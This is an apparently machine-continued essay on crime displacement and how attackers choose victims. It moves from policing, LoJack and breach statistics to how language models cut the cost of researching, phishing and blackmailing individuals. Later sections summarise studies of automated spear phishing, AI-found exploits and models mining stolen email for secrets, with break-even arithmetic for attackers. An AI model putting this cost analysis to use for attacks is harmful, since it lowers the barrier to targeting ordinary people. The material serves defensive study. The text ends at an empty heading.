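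A meta-analysis avoids this counting problem by combining the sizes of the effects. In *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) found 44 suitable studies of policing focused on particular places, but only 16 reported enough data to combine. The average odds ratio for the policed areas was 1.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 1.59. This ratio compares the change in crime in the policed area with the change in a similar area elsewhere. For example, it would be 1.39 if crime fell by about 28%, from 139 offences to 100, in the policed area and stayed level in the other. Crime in neighbouring areas tended to fall slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

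Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Braga and colleagues covered 65 studies of policing at crime "hot spots", small places such as street corners where offences cluster, and found that benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding streets than crime was. They also mention a study by Blattman and colleagues that found modest displacement. Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, reviewed 17 systematic reviews of place-based measures and concluded that these measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. One of the 17 dealt with larger areas, such as whole neighbourhoods and cities, and also found no significant displacement. Many of the 17 reviews draw on the same studies, so they are not independent confirmations.

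The qualification "nearby" matters because a typical evaluation counts crimes in a ring around the treated area. The evaluator will probably notice if 50 burglaries move into the next few streets, but if they scatter across a large city, they can't be distinguished from its normal variation in crime. Evaluators look close by because most offenders prefer to work near home and in places they know. But offenders who travel, or who don't need to travel at all, could go uncounted.

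### Protection that thieves can see

A burglar can see iron bars on a window, but not a safe inside the house. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, used this difference to work out who benefits from a precaution. In his model, x is what a household spends on precautions, s(x) is how much a thief takes once inside, and p is the probability of a break-in. Each household wants to minimise its total cost:

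p·s(x) + x

If thieves can't see the precaution, one household's spending has no effect on p. It only reduces what a thief can take, so the household stops spending when another dollar saves exactly a dollar's worth of property:

−p·s′(x) = 1

If thieves can see the precaution, the household gains a second benefit, because the thief may choose somebody else. Shavell calls this the diversion effect. In the equation below, p₁ is the change in a household's own risk when it alone spends more and its neighbours do not:

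−p₁·s(x) − p·s′(x) = 1

Now suppose that all the households decide together. They can't divert thieves to one another, but if every house is harder to rob, stealing pays less and thieves do less of it. This is the deterrence effect, and p′(x) measures it:

−p′(x)·s(x) − p·s′(x) = 1

One household's hidden safe hardly changes the average return to burglary, so a household acting alone ignores deterrence. Households therefore buy too few hidden precautions for victims as a group, and they may buy too many visible ones. In Shavell's example, a man who bars his windows may be almost certain to send the thief elsewhere, but bars on every house might reduce theft by only half.

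Police guards are a visible precaution on a larger scale. After a terrorist attack on the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted round-the-clock guards at every Jewish institution in the city. Because the reason for the guards had nothing to do with car theft, economists could use the case to study how police presence affects it. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell sharply where the guards stood (by 75%, according to a later paper that cites them) but did not change appreciably outside that narrow area. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined the case in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* and pointed out that the government had moved officers from unprotected blocks to protected ones. This may have made cars easier to steal on the blocks used for comparison, which would exaggerate the effect of the guards.

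### Protection that thieves cannot see

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one, so it doesn't make that car less likely to be stolen. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) asked whether LoJack protected other car owners.

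LoJack arrived city by city, starting in Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994, so Ayres and Levitt could compare changes in car theft between cities with and without it. The University of Notre Dame's *Lojack*, a set of teaching slides on the study, lists data for 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, including figures on local economic conditions, police and the age of the population.

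After LoJack was introduced, car theft fell sharply in the cities and more modestly in the rest of each state. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports declines of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. These raw figures also reflect other changes in those cities, at a time when crime was changing quickly. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three LoJacks installed in a central city prevented one car theft a year. Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably, so thieves do not seem to have switched to them.

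It is surprising that the device had such a large effect, because only about 2% of cars had one five years after it reached a city. The likely explanation lies with the "chop shops" that break up stolen cars for parts. If 3% of cars carry a transmitter, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one of them:

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

With 100 cars the chance is 95%. A single transmitter can lead the police to the whole business, and NBER reports that LoJack helped break up 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone. A small risk per car can therefore be a serious problem for someone who handles many cars, while someone who steals one car for a single trip can mostly ignore it.

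Ayres and Levitt estimate that the car owners who paid for LoJack received less than 10% of its total benefit. Most of the benefit went to other car owners, so few people bought it, even though an additional unit in high-crime areas brought society benefits worth 15 times its cost. Shavell's model predicts this shortage of hidden precautions.

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had the same device. Ford agreed to install LoJack in selected new models in four states, beginning with the Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001, and its dealers advertised it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to follow both the protected cars and the cars that thieves might take instead. He compared each group of cars with its own record before the programme, allowing for each state's existing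 trend. Comparing states with and without LoJack would have overstated its effect, because a theft that moved across the border would lower the count in one state and raise it in the other.

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. In states without LoJack, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 a year, so roughly 18% of the reduction came from thefts moving to other states. The increase was concentrated in the nearest states, within 320 kilometres, where the risk of theft for these models rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase for other models. His explanation is that much of the demand came from dealers in stolen parts, who needed parts for a particular model and did not care which state the car came from.

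The 18% estimate may be too low. Thieves were stealing 3,873 cars of other models a year in the LoJack states, and the estimated change in that number has a standard error of 236. If the remaining 97 or so thefts had moved to those cars, the study could easily have missed it. An earlier version, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), concluded that nearly all of the prevented thefts had moved, largely because it found more thefts of other models in neighbouring states. In the published version, that increase is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence that some thefts moved across state borders is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many did.

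The Mexican cars also provided an accidental test of partial protection. The recovery service was free for the first year, after which only about 60% of owners renewed it. Thieves could not tell which owners had renewed, and the reduction in theft was almost as large in the second year (44%) as in the first (51%). Thieves may not have known that the service could lapse. But together with the American results, the small difference between the years suggests that covering every car adds little if thieves cannot tell which cars are covered.

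### Offenders with a particular victim or goal

Almost everybody in these studies would count as an opportunist, and we can learn little from the averages about people committed to a particular victim or outcome. Abt and colleagues deliberately excluded measures against domestic violence. CREST notes that researchers know far less about changes of target and tactics than about changes of place, and names terrorism as a crime where this gap matters.

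An abusive man whose former wife has changed her locks can still wait for her outside work, turn to her friends or find a new way into her phone, but he will not switch to another woman. Restraining orders give some idea of how people like him respond to a higher risk of punishment. *The Tactical Topography of Stalking Victimization and Management* (Spitzberg, 2002) combined the results of many studies and found that stalkers violated about 40% of such orders. In about a fifth of cases, matters seemed to get worse afterwards. Most of the orders had no known violation, so even a person committed to one victim can sometimes be deterred. However, when an order fails, the same woman suffers again, whereas a burglar who gets past a security measure may rob somebody else next.

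The best-known evidence that committed attackers switch methods comes from studies of terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell but assassinations rose. Incident counts cannot show that the same people switched methods, but the pattern is what one would expect from groups that want publicity or concessions and see hijacking as only one way to get them.

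Whether such switching is benign depends on the substitute. Kidnapping one person may do less harm than hijacking a plane with 100 passengers, but an assassination is worse than a failed attempt to occupy an embassy. A fixed-goal attacker who wants mass casualties will not settle for a lesser crime, so a defender who blocks one route should expect the attacker to look for another. The attacker may not find one, because even a highly motivated person can lack the skill or materials, both of which were among the factors that limited displacement in Cornish and Clarke's account.

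### Offenders who work online

Several of the reasons street criminals stay put are weaker online. The London prostitutes had too far to go, and the Jersey City dealers feared whoever controlled the next corner. The FortiGate intruder, who searched the internet for exposed devices, faced neither problem. Such an intruder can find another victim with almost no effort, and may be able to find another AI model as easily. The 26% displacement figure is therefore a poor forecast for online crime, and is probably too low when the measure protects one victim among thousands of similar ones.

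Online offenders still rely on habits, skills and suppliers, however, and losing these sets them back. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), examines websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. A customer who loses one site should be able to find another within minutes, and attacks recovered quickly when the police took down a single site. But after the FBI closed a group of sites and arrested people in December 2018, attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. Some customers evidently gave up, at least for a while, even though other sites were still operating.

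The Mexican car thefts may be a better guide to online crime than the studies of street corners. The parts dealers wanted a particular car model and did not care where it was stolen. An intruder who knows how to break into one brand of firewall is in a similar position. If the owners in one country secure their devices, the intruder can look for the same brand elsewhere. An evaluator who checked only neighbouring companies, or other brands in the same country, would miss this displacement.

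The American LoJack result could also carry over, because it depended on thieves not knowing which cars had transmitters, rather than on distance. An attacker who tries thousands of accounts, some of them decoys, is much like the chop shop that handles 50 cars. Hidden monitoring of AI accounts might similarly deter heavy users. It would do less to deter someone who needs to succeed only once, since a thief who steals a single car when 3% carry a transmitter has a 97% chance of avoiding one.

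## What breach data show about victim selection

Locks, patrols and hidden transmitters work mainly on offenders who would accept a different victim, so their usefulness depends on how many attackers would do so. Verizon's classification of 2012 breaches gives one estimate.

### A count from 2012

Verizon had records of 621 confirmed breaches from that year, and its analysts classified 487 of them by how the attacker had chosen the victim. They judged 75% to be opportunistic and 25% targeted. The targeted share was almost the same for small and large organisations, at 26% or 27%.

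In 2011, an organisation's size had seemed to matter a great deal, because half of the attacks on large organisations were targeted. SecurityWeek's *Analyzing the Verizon Breach Report* interpreted the 2011 figures as showing that criminals ran automated attacks on smaller firms, which were easier to rob, while targeted attackers concentrated almost entirely on large ones. Verizon attributes the change to the many espionage cases in 2012, in which spies attacked organisations of every size. That could explain a higher targeted share among small organisations, but not why the share among large ones fell from half to about a quarter.

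A change in the mix of cases may be a better explanation. Physical attacks rose to 35% of all breaches in 2012, and many of them were ATM skimming, in which thieves fit a card reader to a cash machine. These thieves probably don't care which bank owns the machine. A large number of skimming cases at big banks would lower the targeted share among large organisations even if spies were as interested in those organisations as before.

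The analysts also rated how difficult each attack was, both in getting in and in what the intruder did afterwards.

| Difficulty | Getting in (520 breaches) | After getting in (476 breaches) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low: an average user could do it | 10% | 2% |
| Low: basic methods or automated tools | 68% | 71% |
| Moderate: skilled techniques, some customisation | 22% | 7% |
| High: advanced skills or extensive resources | Under 1% | 21% |

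Breaking in was rarely difficult for any type of attacker, although espionage cases received most of the moderate difficulty ratings. After entry, most attacks were rated low in difficulty, a fifth were rated high, and few fell in between. These high ratings had made up only 4% in 2011, and Verizon attributes the increase to the larger number of espionage cases. It suggests that attackers who want easy money move on to another victim when an attack gets difficult, whereas spies work towards an employer's long-term goals and try to stay hidden until they have finished.

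This fits what criminologists found about offenders who can and cannot accept a substitute target. However, the ratings compare motives, not ways of choosing a victim, so a thief who had singled out one bank would still count as financially motivated.

### How far to trust the 25%

The 25% is based on the analysts' judgement, because VERIS, Verizon's standard coding scheme, did not cover targeting at the time. The evidence is often ambiguous. For example, a company that finds a malicious email in its accountant's inbox may not know whether the attacker sent one copy or ten thousand.

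The analysts did not classify 134 of the 621 breaches. The targeted share of the 621 would be about 20% if all of those were opportunistic and about 41% if all were targeted.

The result also depends on who contributed cases. Nineteen organisations did, including the US Secret Service, several police forces and a few forensic firms. Verizon's own cases came from paid investigations. A corner shop that wipes an infected computer and carries on would probably never appear in the data, which makes opportunistic attacks look rarer than they are. Undetected espionage is also missing, which makes targeted attacks look rarer, and nobody knows which omission is larger. Two-thirds of the breaches in the data took months or longer to discover, and espionage made up a large part of these.

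Even complete breach data would not show what share of attackers are opportunistic, because one attacker can cause many breaches. Suppose one gang breaks into 75 companies with the same password-guessing program, while 25 spies break into one chosen company each. Counting the gang as one attacker, three-quarters of the breaches are opportunistic, but 25 of the 26 attackers chose a specific target. The share of breaches is useful to a company deciding whether to patch its servers, but an AI developer deals with attackers account by account, so it would need the share of attackers, which the 2012 figures don't give.

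### What an exploited vulnerability reveals

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, about 35 times as many as the 2013 edition. It has chapters on attackers, methods, industries and regions, but none on whether attackers singled out their victims, although VERIS now has a field for this. Anyone who wants a current figure for targeting has to infer it from what the report does measure.

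How a breach began might indicate how the victim was chosen. Excluding employees' errors and misuse, 31% of breaches began with an exploited software vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing came next at 16%. Stolen credentials, previously the most common way in, fell to 13%, though about three points of that drop came from a change in the categories. The increase in exploited vulnerabilities does not necessarily mean that attackers became more opportunistic.

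But targeted attackers need weaknesses to exploit too. When the Chinese state group Silk Typhoon broke into the US Treasury, it exploited a vulnerability in the software behind a supplier's cloud-based support service. Exploitation was also less common where espionage was rare, the opposite of what we would expect if it were a sign of opportunism. In North America, espionage was a motive in 3% of breaches, and 30% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the figures were 27% and 47%, and in Asia and the Pacific 36% and 42%. Among organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, where practically every breach with a known motive was financial, only 26% began this way. Because contributors differ from region to region, these comparisons don't prove that the spies were the ones exploiting vulnerabilities, but they do show that the 31% figure can't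 be used as the share of opportunistic attacks.

The attacker's motive is a somewhat better guide to whether a victim was targeted, since spies usually want particular information. About 13% of the breaches in the 2026 report involved espionage, but this share also depends on which breaches are in the sample. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that espionage accounted for 17% of breaches in the 2025 edition, up 163% from the year before. The 2025 edition attributes that growth mainly to espionage cases that had become public. The later fall to 13% therefore doesn't show that spies became less active, especially as Verizon had expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware and extortion. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware, which appears in 48% of the breaches, may be overrepresented because examples are easy to find.

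Verizon excludes attacks on individuals unless an organisation also suffered a loss. Its figures therefore omit almost all targeted attackers such as abusive husbands who read their wives' messages, however common they are.

### Why attackers reuse the same few weaknesses

An opportunist's choice of weakness determines who is at risk, and attackers tend to choose the same weaknesses. In *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, Allodi (2015) studied 75.7 million attacks that Symantec's security products detected between July 2009 and December 2012, which used 374 vulnerabilities. The most heavily attacked 5% of Windows vulnerabilities accounted for 91% of the attacks on Windows, and the top 5% in office software and similar programs accounted for 94% of the attacks on those programs. For web browsers, the top 10% accounted for 91%.

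Allodi found that, in general, fewer than 10% of exploited vulnerabilities account for more than 90% of attacks. Browser plug-ins, such as Flash Player, are a large exception, since they received about a third of all attacks in the data. The most attacked 10% of plug-in vulnerabilities drew only 31% of the attacks on plug-ins. Allodi suspects that people seldom updated plug-ins, so many old vulnerabilities stayed useful to attackers at once.

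Allodi explains the general pattern by proposing a "work-averse attacker". An attacker who has a reliable exploit, meaning a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, can use it on every computer with that vulnerability. A second exploit takes money or effort to obtain and adds few new victims, so the attacker waits until the first stops working. If this is right, attackers should use exploits for the same program one after another, with little overlap. Allodi found this in Apple's QuickTime, where attacks on one vulnerability rose quickly after attacks on another had dropped sharply, and found a less clear version in Internet Explorer. Two examples are weak evidence. Attacks could also be concentrated on a few vulnerabilities because a few criminals supply ready-made exploits to everybody else, in which case the pattern would reflect the suppliers' choices more than the attackers'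 aversion to work.

More recent data also show attackers still using old exploits. Over 12 months, Verizon found activity against 991 of the 1,526 vulnerabilities on CISA's list of those known to have been exploited. Nearly half of the 991 were attacked almost every day, and about 80% of this persistent group dated from before 2024. That range is much wider than one exploit at a time for each program, but the two findings are compatible because a vulnerability attacked once a day counts as persistent while adding almost nothing to the total volume. Verizon also notes that AI tools could change this pattern by making new exploits easier to develop.

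Allodi limits his conclusions to untargeted attacks because his data came mostly from home computers, and a single targeted attack would not stand out among millions of others. A company that fixed only the vulnerabilities attacked most often would avoid most of the attacks in his data, but a spy targeting that company could use one it had left unfixed.

### Getting in first and choosing afterwards

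Many criminals now get into networks indiscriminately and then decide which ones to pursue further. Verizon's two definitions fit this poorly because they assume the attacker chooses a victim only once.

In the trade in network access, one criminal gains access and another chooses the victim. Initial access brokers take whatever access they can get, by breaking into networks or collecting working passwords, and advertise it to other criminals. The buyer, often a ransomware group, picks from the broker's list. According to Verizon, an ordinary user's account typically sells for around $700 and an administrator's for around $1,300. Administrator accounts sell for more because they already give wide control over the network, which saves the buyer work.

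Both prices are tiny compared with a typical ransom. The median payment in 2025 was $139,875, so a group that bought ordinary accounts at $700 each would recover the purchase price if about one victim in 200 paid that much. The main expense is the labour after entry, which includes spreading through the network, finding data that matter to the victim and negotiating. A group therefore has reason to choose carefully which victims to pursue once it has access, even when it isn't worth being selective about which accounts to buy.

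Breaking in also makes it easier to choose victims. Herley's attacker has trouble telling from outside who is a viable target, but an intruder can read a company's emails, plans and accounts, and may learn what it earns and how badly it needs its computers. Intruders took internal documents of this kind more often than any other data, in 67% of breaches, although many may have wanted them only for extortion.

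It is hard to show how often a stolen password leads to ransomware. Verizon found that 73% of the ransomware victims it studied had suffered a leak of login details within the year, and that half of these had one in the 95 days before a gang named them as victims. But small organisations in the data had a median of seven such leaks a year, and larger ones about 20. An organisation with seven leaks spread evenly over the year would never be more than about 52 days past its most recent one, whether or not anybody attacked it. The 95-day figure is therefore weak evidence that the leaks caused the attacks.

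Verizon describes many ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses as opportunistic. About 96% of the ransomware victims whose size it knew had fewer than 1,000 employees, and it concludes that ransomware hits small organisations disproportionately. The 96% doesn't show this, because far fewer than 4% of all organisations have 1,000 employees or more. Large organisations are, if anything, overrepresented among the victims. Criminals may prefer them for their money, but large organisations also have more devices for an indiscriminate attacker to find by chance, and their breaches are more likely to become known.

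Some ransomware groups clearly choose the victim first. A caller who pretends to be a locked-out employee has to know which company's help desk to call. Verizon counts this as pretexting, a deception in which the attacker and victim exchange messages or talk. Only 6% of breaches began with pretexting, but these included a significant number of high-profile ransomware cases. But the most expensive attacks are not necessarily the most carefully targeted. An attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production for five weeks and cost an estimated £1.9 billion, but the size of the loss doesn't show whether the attackers were looking for a carmaker.

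Criminals who break into many organizations at once and try to extort them all have been less successful lately. The CL0P group is known for exploiting a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, stealing data from many of its users at once and threatening to publish it. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) reports that such campaigns now bring disappointing returns, and that groups copying CL0P's approach have fared no better. Victims have learned that paying neither removes their legal duty to report the theft nor stops the thieves from keeping the data and demanding more money.

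Ransomware victims are paying less often. In the cases for which Verizon knew the outcome, 69% did not pay in 2025, up from 65% the year before. Verizon also compared the victims that gangs named publicly with the payments it could trace, and found that the typical gang collected from only about 9% of them. That figure is rough, because gangs invent some victims and may not name those who pay quickly. Verizon expects falling payments to make gangs target victims more broadly. Gangs might equally put more work into the few victims most likely to pay, or do both if breaking in still takes little effort.

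Spies can also gain access first and choose their targets afterward. In July 2025, Chinese state groups used a set of previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into hundreds of networks. The flaws determined which networks they could enter, but they still had to decide which ones were worth the weeks or months of careful work that espionage takes.

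## How AI changes the cost of singling out a victim

Choosing victims carefully has been expensive because people have had to do the work. Herley argues that this expense protects most internet users, who aren't worth an hour of a criminal's time. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of that work for a few cents.

An attack on a particular person has about six steps. The attacker finds the person's contact details, researches them, sends a believable message, gets into an account or device, sorts through the contents and turns them into money. AI has made the research, the message and the sorting much cheaper. It has also made some ways of getting in cheaper, but it has done less to help criminals get paid. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers became more productive at researching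 targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

### Finding, researching and approaching one person

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searched the web for a person, wrote a profile and composed an email based on it. The researchers tested it on 101 people recruited around universities, who had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The tool cost about four cents an email. Doing the same job by hand for four people took the researchers about 34 minutes per person.

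The participants were randomly assigned to four groups of about 25. The first group received an ordinary phishing email, the second an email written by human experts, and the third tailored emails written by the tool. The fourth received the tool's tailored emails after a person had checked and sometimes edited them.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Starting with only email addresses, they found public information linked to 4,010 of them. Open-weight models running on the researchers' own machines wrote tailored emails to 3,310 of these people, at about three cents each. A senior security researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Most of the remaining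 staff got one of two generic emails.

| Email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.7% (AI-written), 4.1% (human-written) |
| Written by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored automatically | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored automatically, then checked by a person | 56% | Not tested |

The tie at 54% is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 25 people in a group, the true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points. The human experts also sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research, so nobody compared the tool's tailoring with a person's. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same sample and click rates.

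Czybik and colleagues did compare handwritten emails with automated ones, and the handwritten emails had a clearly higher click rate. But seven minutes of work at the average US wage costs about $4, so each click on a handwritten email would cost about $17, compared with 30 cents for an automated one. Their click rates may be lower than Heiding's partly because the university had warned its staff a week earlier that phishing tests were coming. However, the university let the emails through its spam filter, which a real attacker would have to get past.

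Czybik and colleagues say that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but everybody who got a tailored email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information. About 5% of these clicked on the human-written version and 7% on the AI-written one. Compared with this group, people who got tailored emails were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to click. This estimate is rough because it rests on a few dozen clicks.

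People with the most public information were the least likely to click on a tailored email. Only 6.3% of them did, about half the rate of everyone else. The models reused a median of 17% of the words in the longer profiles, compared with 18% in the others, which can hardly explain the gap. These people may be warier, or get more email from strangers. If the pattern holds elsewhere, automated tailoring works worst on prominent people, whom a targeted attacker is more likely to pursue.

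Personal details make a phishing email more convincing only if they are right. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails with one to four levels of detail about their jobs. Each added level raised the odds that people said they would click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled between the least and the most detailed emails. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake and had supplied the details themselves, so the survey is better evidence of what makes a message believable than of how often an attack would work. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested AI-written emails based on public social media data, and readers likewise found the more personalised emails less suspicious.

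Attackers already use language models for "hyper-personalized" deception, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the security company's investigations of break-ins.

### From $20 to 20 cents

Suppose that a successful attack brings in $136, the figure Heiding and colleagues use. Thirty-four minutes of work at the US average of $34.55 an hour costs about $20. For the automated version, assume a cost of $0.20, which is several times what either team paid per email and leaves room for failed runs and new sender addresses. The attacker breaks even when the success rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success:

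By hand: $20 / $136 = 14.7%, or about one success in 7 attempts

Automated: $0.20 / $136 = 0.147%, or one success in 680 attempts

An attempt counts as successful here only if the attacker receives money, and few clicks lead to that. There is no good estimate of how few, so Heiding and colleagues borrow three figures from legitimate online marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. The table shows the average revenue per attempt at the two click rates for automated emails.

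| Share of clicks that bring in $136 | If 54% click | If 10% click |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.44 | $0.08 |
| 2.35% | $1.73 | $0.32 |
| 7.9% | $5.80 | $1.07 |

All six are far below the $20 cost of attacking by hand, but five are above the $0.20 cost of an automated attack. Automation therefore makes the attack profitable in those five cases, although the margins are thin at the lower click rate.

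The attacker also has to build the tool. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours, worth $16,120. An automated attack on 1,000 people would then cost $16,320, and reaching another 1,000 would add only $200. Doing the same work by hand would cost $20,000 for every 1,000 people, so automation is cheaper above about 800 people. Tailored phishing has become scalable over a wide range of target numbers, even though every recipient gets a different message. The fixed cost still matters, because at a 10% click rate and the median conversion rate, the attacker would need to reach about 135,000 people to recover the cost of building the tool.

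*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as ending a trade-off between depth and breadth. Attackers used to either put a lot of effort into one valuable target or use the same simple attack on millions of people, and they almost never managed both. With a language model, one attacker can study each of 100,000 people and attack each one differently.

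A tailored message does not make an attack targeted. Somebody who sends individually researched emails to a whole city and pursues whoever clicks is still an opportunist. Investigators can no longer rely on a personal message as a sign that an attacker singled out the recipient. It used to be a fairly good sign, because nobody would have done that much research on a recipient they hadn't singled out.

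### Getting in

Criminals can also break in by exploiting software flaws instead of tricking somebody, and they have mostly looked for flaws in programs with many users. Carlini and colleagues point out that a program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so it has rarely been worth the effort. To test whether AI changes this, they had a model read the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54, of which 19 were real and three were serious.

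The search cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought this too expensive for criminals, given how few people used each extension. They also wrote that models were not yet good at finding unknown flaws in popular software. Both judgements date from 2025, and models have since become far more capable. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reported the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop a program that exploits a previously unknown flaw. The attacker had planned to use it on a wide scale.

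The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who hand whole operations to AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions on their own. CyberInsider reports that it draws on break-ins Mandiant investigated and activity Google detected on its own services. In the main example, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud account and used it to run several agents. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the criminal planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed problems as they arose, and the operation collected thousands of login details.

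That criminal was an opportunist, so the case is evidence that AI speeds up broad attacks, not that criminals are tailoring them. But it suggests that 260 hours is now too high an estimate for building an attack tool, even though this tool did a different job. ITPro also reports that in April Mandiant caught an intruder running AI on hijacked cloud machines at the victim's expense. Google selects the cases it describes, so we can't infer from them how common such operations are.

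### Sorting what is stolen

Ransomware groups lock every victim's files because nearly everyone wants their files back. A particular victim might pay more to keep a secret, but until recently a person had to read all of that victim's messages to find one. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could find such secrets in half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron.

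In the first test, which searched emails for passwords, ordinary scanning software found about 300, and almost a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found more than 600 and was right over 95% of the time, but it cost between $60 and $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the software. When the emails were translated into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the software found less than a tenth as many passwords as in English, while the model did about equally well in every language. A criminal who could previously search only English-language data can now search data in many other languages.

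Finding a secret takes more than recognising a pattern. The researchers gave a model all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. In one case it correctly identified an affair between the employee and a colleague, although the researchers had not asked about affairs. Only the most capable model they tried could do this reliably, and running it on every employee would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per person. That was too expensive for indiscriminate use in 2025, but prices were falling quickly. A small model already outperformed the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in these emails, at less than a hundredth of the price.

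In these tests, the researchers already had the data and sent no threats. The tests show that a model can find material for blackmail, but they don't measure how many victims would pay.

### Telling viable targets from the rest

When attempts are cheap, attackers also don't need to choose victims as accurately. In the example above, the attacker who works by hand needs about one success in 7 attempts, and the automated attacker needs one in 680. If one person in 10,000 is viable, Herley's formula implies that the manual attack is profitable only if the signs used to pick victims are about 1,700 times as common among viable people as among others. For the automated attack, 15 times is enough. That is roughly the accuracy of the mammograms Herley used to show how hard the manual attacker's task is.

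In a population of a million, 100 people would then be viable targets. An attacker who finds half of them takes in $6,800. That would pay for 340 attempts by hand or 34,000 automated ones, almost all of which could fail before the automated attacker lost money.

AI might also improve the signs that attackers use to choose victims. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a model with access to one victim's messages could work out which of that person's contacts would be easiest to deceive, but they did not test this. Another of their experiments shows that finding something rare remains hard. They had a model search a million random images from the web for private financial documents. It flagged 210, of which 12 were real. At about one cent an image, each real document cost more than $800 to find.

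Herley argues that scammers mention Nigeria because the implausible story puts off people who would never pay, which saves the scammers from spending time on them. If he is right, AI could make scam emails more believable. With a chatbot writing the replies, a scammer could use a better story even though it would attract more people who will never pay. Scambaiters would also waste much less of the scammer's time.

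Attackers who already have a victim in mind, such as an abusive ex-partner, gain less from better sorting of potential victims. Carlini and colleagues also expected little change for governments, which could already afford skilled people. But when a contractor charges $10,000 or more for access to an inbox, even a government will find only fairly important people worth spying on. A much lower price could add minor officials and local activists to its targets.

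### Getting paid

Heiding and colleagues leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this makes phishing look more profitable than it is. If money mules and other helpers take $100 of every $136 stolen, the break-even success rate for the automated attack rises from 0.147% to 0.56%, and only three of the six cases in the revenue table remain profitable.

Automation makes the cost of cashing out more important relative to the others. With a 54% click rate and the median conversion rate, an attacker needs about 79 attempts for each success. Made by hand, those attempts cost about $1,580, far more than the helpers' $100. Automated, they cost about $16, so most of the attacker's spending goes on getting the money out. A bank that makes cashing out harder therefore hurts an automated attacker more than an email provider does by doubling the cost of sending a message.

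Carlini and colleagues gave a model control of a logged-in session at a real bank and told it to transfer $500, which it did for about $3 of computing. But they note that the attack they were simulating would not have worked at that bank, because the bank requires a second confirmation from the customer before paying a new recipient.

Blackmail avoids the bank's checks, but the victim can refuse to pay, as a growing share of ransomware victims do. A threat based on somebody's actual secrets may be harder to ignore than a threat to publish a mass of company files, but no one has yet measured how much more people would pay.

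### Defenders automate too

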